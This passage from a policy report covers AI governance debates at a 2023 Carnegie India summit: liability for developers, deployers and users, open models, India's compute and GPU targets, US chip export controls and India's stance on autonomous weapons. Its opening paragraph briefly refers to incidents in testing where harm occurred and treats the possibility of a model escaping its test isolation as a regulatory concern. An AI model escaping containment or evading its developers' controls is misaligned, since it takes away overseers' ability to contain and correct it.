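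In these incidents the harm occurred during testing, which exposes a weakness in Sellitto's sequence, where company testing is the safeguard before release. The incidents also support Weaver's view that developers cannot reliably predict what their most advanced models will do. A law could still usefully specify how securely companies must isolate models under test, without anyone first calculating the chance of an escape.

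### Who should answer for harm?

Claybaugh suggested that AI law should borrow from data protection law, which gives different duties to different parties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. India's 2023 data protection act calls the controller a "data fiduciary". Claybaugh wanted similar clarity about AI developers, deployers and users, and she said the G7's code of conduct contained some similar ideas. She expected businesses to be more comfortable adopting AI if they knew who was accountable for what.

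Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a bank builds a loan assistant on it, and a customer uses the assistant to apply for a loan:

- If the model reveals private information that it absorbed in training, the developer should answer for it, because only the developer could have cleaned the training data.
- If the assistant wrongly turns away people who write in Tamil, the bank should answer for it. The bank chose this use and could have tested the assistant in Tamil first.
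- If the customer gets the assistant to write a false payslip, the customer has committed fraud, though the bank and the developer may also have had a duty to make the assistant refuse.

The comparison with data protection is imperfect because a controller instructs its processor and can ask what it is doing, while the bank usually cannot inspect the model's training data or change how the developer trained it. The bank chooses how to use the model but may know the least about it. A law that puts duties on deployers therefore has to make developers share information. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them.

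Who bears responsibility also depends on which data protection law a government copies. India's act places almost all duties on the fiduciary, even for work that a processor does. If a government copied that act and treated the bank as the fiduciary and the developer as the processor, the developer would avoid most of the responsibility. Meta, which develops models, would benefit from such a rule, but MediaNama does not report that Claybaugh asked for it.

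Weaver said the debate should begin by acknowledging that existing law applies to AI. A bank that uses a model to discriminate is still discriminating. Walker of Google had made a similar point that year, telling The Hill that "every agency" should be an AI agency and that new policy should fill gaps in existing law.

According to MediaNama, Weaver thought existing law could also fill the gaps left by risk-based regulation. Existing law works better for ordinary harms than for the frontier models she was worried about. Most liability law applies after the damage is done, and a court in a negligence case commonly asks whether the defendant could have foreseen it. If nobody can predict what a model will do, negligence is harder to prove. Strict liability avoids that problem by making a company pay whether or not it was careless, but a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

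### Open models

Responsibility is hardest to assign when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. According to *Navigating the Complexities of Open Source AI* (Pandey, 2023), two speakers from the third panel, "The Evolving AI Landscape", discussed this problem. Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, said that companies like his could supply open-source software as building blocks for India's digital public infrastructure. Meta had released its Llama 2 model that July and described it as open source.

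Lea Gimpel of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, said that Llama would not qualify as open source under the usual definition for software, because its licence restricts how people may use it. There was no agreed definition of open-source AI. She did not think developers had to publish all their training data for others to build on a model, and suggested that a representative sample might be enough. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself, which is close to what Gimpel suggested.

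Abraham set a higher standard, saying that outsiders can confirm a model is safe only if the developer releases the source code, the training data and a scholarly paper. He also said Meta offered "limited, not full" transparency about its code. By his standard, outsiders could not fully confirm Meta's claims about its models. He added that Meta had kept its Voicebox model private because it could produce deepfakes by imitating a person's voice from a three-second sample.

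Gimpel pointed out that the industry had no standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, and that developers cannot monitor what people do with it afterwards. She proposed looking for a bottleneck that every user must pass through. Governments could make cloud providers liable for misuse of the models they host, or require a licence to operate certain models. She expected the open-source community to criticise this.

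Her proposal would reach large models, which need rented data centres, but not small ones that people can run on their own computers. It could also raise costs for the small Indian firms that Nilekani hoped would adapt open models, since cloud providers would pass on the expense of checking customers. Mohanty and Sahu report a consensus at the summit that India would use both open and proprietary models. They add that India had adopted a policy in 2014 favouring open-source software in government, and had yet to decide whether it covered AI.

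### Opportunity in the South, risk in the North

Weaver said that much of the past year's conversation about AI in the Global South had been about its opportunities, while most of it in the Global North had been about its risks. Rahul Matthan of the law firm Trilegal added that the South was "thinking about regulation to enable benefit". He said India's data protection law and its technical systems for sharing data were meant to let people use data to their advantage, and that India would do itself a disservice if its rules kept it from benefiting from AI.

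Matthan's version is more useful than Weaver's because it describes a purpose for regulation rather than a mood. India's account aggregators illustrate what Matthan meant. People can use these regulated firms to send their own bank records to a lender to get credit, so the rules create a service as well as limit abuse.

The contrast was too simple as a description of governments, even in 2023. Singh told ThePrint that India looked at AI regulation from the "point of user harm". India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Mohanty and Sahu cite the G20 declaration of September 2023, which called for a "pro-innovation governance approach", as an example of India's message, but the United States, Japan and the large European economies had agreed to it too.

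Rich countries have since begun to talk more about opportunity. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park summit, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The next summit, in New Delhi, was to address "AI opportunities and AI divides", according to Brookings' *TechTank AI Summit transcript* (2026).

In his December 2025 remarks on India's approach, Chaudhuri contrasted India with countries like the United States and China, where he said discussions often revolved around superintelligence, according to The Tribune. Grouping China with the United States suggests a divide between the countries that build the most advanced models and those that mainly use them.

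## What was said about computing power, export controls and military AI?

Computing power largely determines which countries can build advanced AI models and which can only use them. The summit's discussions did not settle how much computing power India needed. American officials offered India closer cooperation on technology while their government was tightening its controls on chip exports. In two UN votes, one before the summit and one after, India opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action.

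### How much compute does India need?

Mohanty and Ranjan (2024) wrote up the debate on compute for Carnegie India in *India's Compute Conundrum*. They describe compute as a stack of graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once), the data centres that house them, and the software that runs on them. They trace the shortage of compute to the cost of the materials and machines for making chips, a lack of people who can build and maintain the systems, and the concentration of these resources in a few companies, mostly in rich countries.

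India could respond by building enough capacity to train large, general-purpose models, as China had resolved to do, or by making better use of its existing capacity to train small models for particular tasks, often starting from open-source ones. Nilekani had recommended the second option on the summit's first evening, while Chandrasekhar wanted sovereign AI.

These options require very different amounts of computing power, as a rough calculation shows. Training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10^22 calculations. One with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25, more than 400 times as many. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, the small model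 takes about 58,000 chip-hours and the large one 25 million. A thousand chips would finish training the small model in two and a half days and the large one in nearly three years.

Mohanty and Ranjan compared the Indian government's target of 25,000 GPUs with Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 H100s in 2024, 14 times as many. The gap in computing power may have been even wider, since India's target was not limited to chips as fast as the H100. But on the assumptions above, 25,000 linked H100s could train the large model in about six weeks. India's target was thus big enough for an occasional large training run, but too small to keep up with companies that run many experiments, serve huge numbers of users and now train models that need many times more compute.

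Mohanty and Ranjan thought large general models had limited value for a strategy built on specific uses, and they did not advise the government to match Meta. They suggested renting private capacity when demand grew. They also advised against rules that tie computing to a particular place, because such rules would keep India from taking full part in the global AI market. To cut AI's carbon emissions, they proposed research into nuclear fusion, although no power station runs on fusion yet.

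They reported two ideas from the summit for sharing compute. One was a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory where many countries share machines that few could afford alone. Researchers would draw on an international pool of compute, with agreements on moving data across borders. This would clearly appeal to poorer countries. But physicists at CERN publish their results, whereas a trained model can be worth a great deal to a company or an army, so members would probably argue over who could use the machines and for what.

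The other idea was DPI for compute. Small data centres would follow common technical standards, so that a business could move its work between them instead of depending on one big cloud provider. This would suit firms that run or adapt small models. It would be much less useful for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and slow links between distant sites would delay them all. A government that chose DPI for compute would therefore also be favouring small models.

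India has since passed its target. In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told parliament that the government's shared facility had 38,231 GPUs, which start-ups and universities could use for about 65 rupees an hour (IANS 2026). The facility is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. The government had said at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that it would add another 20,000 GPUs, according to Bean's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*, but in November its Digital India website still gave the total as more than 38,000.

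These totals can exceed the number of GPUs actually running. By June 2025, suppliers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. By October 2026, the bigger problem was low demand. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government planned to let suppliers sell computing time to customers worldwide. It also promised to buy five years of time on the next 10,000 chips, so it will bear the cost if there are too few Indian users.

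The government has backed both large and small models. By August 2026 it had selected 12 large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight small language models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The largest model already released, from the start-up Sarvam AI, has 105 billion parameters. The government had also granted 9.3 million GPU-hours to 237 projects. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, less than the small model in the calculation above would need. At full use, 38,231 GPUs could supply the total in about ten days. The selected models may have separate allocations, in which case the GPUs are used more heavily than these figures suggest.

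India now has enough chips for a great deal of work on small models, but this does not settle whether it should build large ones. Weak demand could mean that small models meet most Indian needs, or that developers lack data, skilled staff or paying customers. The national total also does not show how many linked chips one team can use at once, since the government buys time from more than a dozen companies.

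Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, thinks the mission's money should go to data in Indian languages. He cites an estimate that compute subsidies take over 40 per cent of its budget of 103.7 billion rupees, and argues that compute will get cheaper without India's help. The cost of a given level of capability does fall each year. But a start-up that waits for lower prices may lose its market to a foreign rival, and cheap chips help only if their makers' governments allow the sale.

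### Would the United States sell India the chips?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, which gives the US government power over who gets them. In October 2022 it introduced rules requiring a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China. A year later it closed loopholes and extended the requirement to more countries, but not to India.

Thea Rozman Kendler of the US Commerce Department gave the summit's keynote on these controls. Carnegie India's programme lists only its title, "Export Controls", but she had explained the policy at Stanford University a month earlier. She said there that the department preferred to act with allies but "could not wait" for them before updating the chip rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023). She added that it would "not hesitate to act unilaterally" to protect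 national security.

A country can impose export controls faster by acting alone, but doing so gives other countries' companies a chance to take the business its own companies lose. The United States could accept that risk with AI chips because its companies had few serious competitors. The same policy allowed the United States to change the terms of supply for a buyer like India without India's agreement.

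After the keynote, Kendler joined a panel with Vani Rao, who handled relations with the Americas at India's foreign ministry, Peter Sandler of the European Commission's trade department, and Ansgar Baums of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. The programme does not summarise their discussion. *India's Quest for Advanced Technology in the Era of Export Controls* (Bhandari, 2023), which Carnegie India published before the summit, sets out the case for Indian concern.

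Bhandari said American tariffs on China could benefit India, because factories might move there, but export controls would not, because they cut off goods that often have no substitute. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, had followed the United States in imposing export controls, though without naming China as the target. Their rules were likely to require a licence for exports to every country, including India. China had responded with its own controls on gallium, germanium and graphite, which are used in chips and batteries.

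He also warned India against becoming a route for banned goods, because of concerns that Russian entities had obtained advanced chips through the country. But he was hopeful, because the two governments had begun a Strategic Trade Dialogue in 2023 to discuss export controls, and members of the US Congress had introduced bills to make sales to India easier.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It exempted 18 close allies from most limits on advanced chips and nearly barred sales to China, Russia and other adversaries. India and most other countries fell into a middle group. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, not counting small orders or sales through specially approved companies.

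India's shared facility alone now has about three-quarters as many GPUs as the cap would have allowed, although some are slower than an H100 and small orders would not have counted towards the cap. The cap would probably have troubled private data centre companies more than the government. It would also have forced India to ask for exceptions just as it was trying to build sovereign AI. The argument for such a cap was that chips sold to a friendly country can still end up serving a Chinese company, through smuggling or remote rental.

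The cap never took effect because the Trump administration said on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In February 2026 India and the United States said in a joint statement that they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and other data centre equipment. Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* summarises a session on AI exports in New Delhi that month, at which American officials spoke. Bean suggests that the United States could go further and recertify used GPUs for sale to India's shared facility.

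India still depends on a supply of GPUs it does not control. Digital India describes them as "primarily manufactured in one country", and the government is finalising plans for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The plan to sell surplus computing time worldwide could revive Bhandari's worry about India as a conduit. Indian suppliers will need to know who their foreign customers are if they want to keep buying American chips.

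### The cooperative side of the same policy

Jonathan Finer, the US deputy national security adviser, spoke on the first evening about the cooperative side of American policy. He said the US and India had removed many of the barriers between them and could soon work together on semiconductors, AI, quantum computing and space. He called iCET, their joint technology programme, "the engine that is propelling our partnership into the future", according to SPAN (2024), a magazine published by the US embassy in New Delhi.

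One of his examples was NISAR, a $1.5 billion Earth-mapping satellite built by the two countries' space agencies. He expected it to launch in early 2024, but it launched on an Indian rocket in July 2025. NISAR is better evidence of cooperation in space than in AI, since the agencies agreed to build it in 2014, long before iCET.

The iCET panel on 6 December included Tarun Chhabra, the White House official for technology and national security; Nivruti Rai of Invest India; and executives from two American companies with business at stake. General Atomics was negotiating to sell India armed drones. Lam Research makes machines for chip factories and had offered to help train Indian engineers. It had warned investors that the 2022 US export controls on China would cost it at least $2 billion in sales the following year. A chip industry in India would give Lam a new market while those controls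 restricted its sales to China.

Export controls and iCET both aimed to keep advanced technology away from China and build it up among partners. But the administration that launched iCET left India off the diffusion rule's list of 18 exempt allies two years later, which showed the limits of India's standing as a partner.

iCET survived the change of president under another name. When Modi visited Donald Trump in Washington on 13 February 2025, the two governments replaced it with TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. TRUST keeps the work on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology and adds areas such as critical minerals and energy, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the Indian government. It also promises a roadmap for building AI infrastructure of American origin in India.

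Carnegie India's *TRUST and Tariffs* (2025) called TRUST "essentially a rebranded iCET" and warned that trade disputes were straining the relationship. The disputes worsened in August 2025, when the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent. It cut them only after the two sides reached a trade deal in February 2026. That same month, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and other materials for AI. Technology cooperation continued through a change of president and a trade war, though American priorities moved from restricting where chips went towards selling more of them.

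### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave the keynote on military AI. A notice from her office, UNODA's *We are at a crossroads with technological developments* (2023), takes its title from the speech. She explained her views more fully in a podcast released five days after the summit, Bhandari and Nakamitsu's *Izumi Nakamitsu on Exploring the Geopolitics of Technology* (2023).

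Nakamitsu compared the task with the UN's work on nuclear disarmament. She wanted to involve the private sector, because most of the technology comes from companies' research, and she argued that evidence-based rules could speed up the adoption of military AI. This is plausible, because officers may refuse to rely on a system that nobody has tested to an agreed standard. But setting that standard would require data from trials and combat, which armed forces usually keep secret. The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness, because inspectors can count warheads and measure enriched uranium but would struggle to detect a software update that removes a drone's need for human approval.

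She then joined a panel whose members came from governments and institutions with different stakes in the question:

- Anupam Ray, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva
- Eric Desautels, who worked on emerging technologies and arms control at the US State Department
- Raj Shukla, a retired Indian lieutenant general
- John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford
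- Isaac Ben-Israel of Tel-Aviv University

Carnegie India's organisers asked them to discuss the risks of military AI and the scope for regulating it, and noted that the Global North seemed increasingly worried about the national security risks. The programme does not include their answers. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control. The United States preferred voluntary commitments and had drafted a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries had endorsed, though India had not.

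India also opposed a binding treaty. On 1 November 2023, the day it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, it voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, which the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee passed by 164 votes to 5. India voted no again on 22 December, alongside Russia, Belarus and Mali, when the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4. The United States and most of the Global South voted in favour, so India was not speaking for the Global South on this subject.

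The resolution only asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report on them. India objected that the resolution would duplicate talks already under way in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. India also considered a binding agreement premature. Its case for Geneva was reasonable, because the main military powers take part there and a treaty without them would cover few of the weapons that matter. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the rest.

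India has remained cautious and did not endorse the outcome of a 2024 conference in Seoul on responsible military AI. CENJOWS, a defence think tank in New Delhi, calls this a "wait and watch" approach. But in a 2026 keynote, Indian Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal stressed the need for responsible governance of AI in defence, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. A country can support responsible governance and still refuse a treaty, particularly if it does not trust its two nuclear-armed neighbours to comply.

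The government experts who meet in Geneva have since produced a final report. In the Carnegie India article *Will a UN Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Arrive Too Late?*, Charukeshi Bhatt calls the report a key milestone towards a possible instrument on these weapons and notes that it has drawn both praise and criticism. The work has stayed in the forum India preferred in 2023, but the binding treaty that Guterres wanted by 2026 is still only a possibility.
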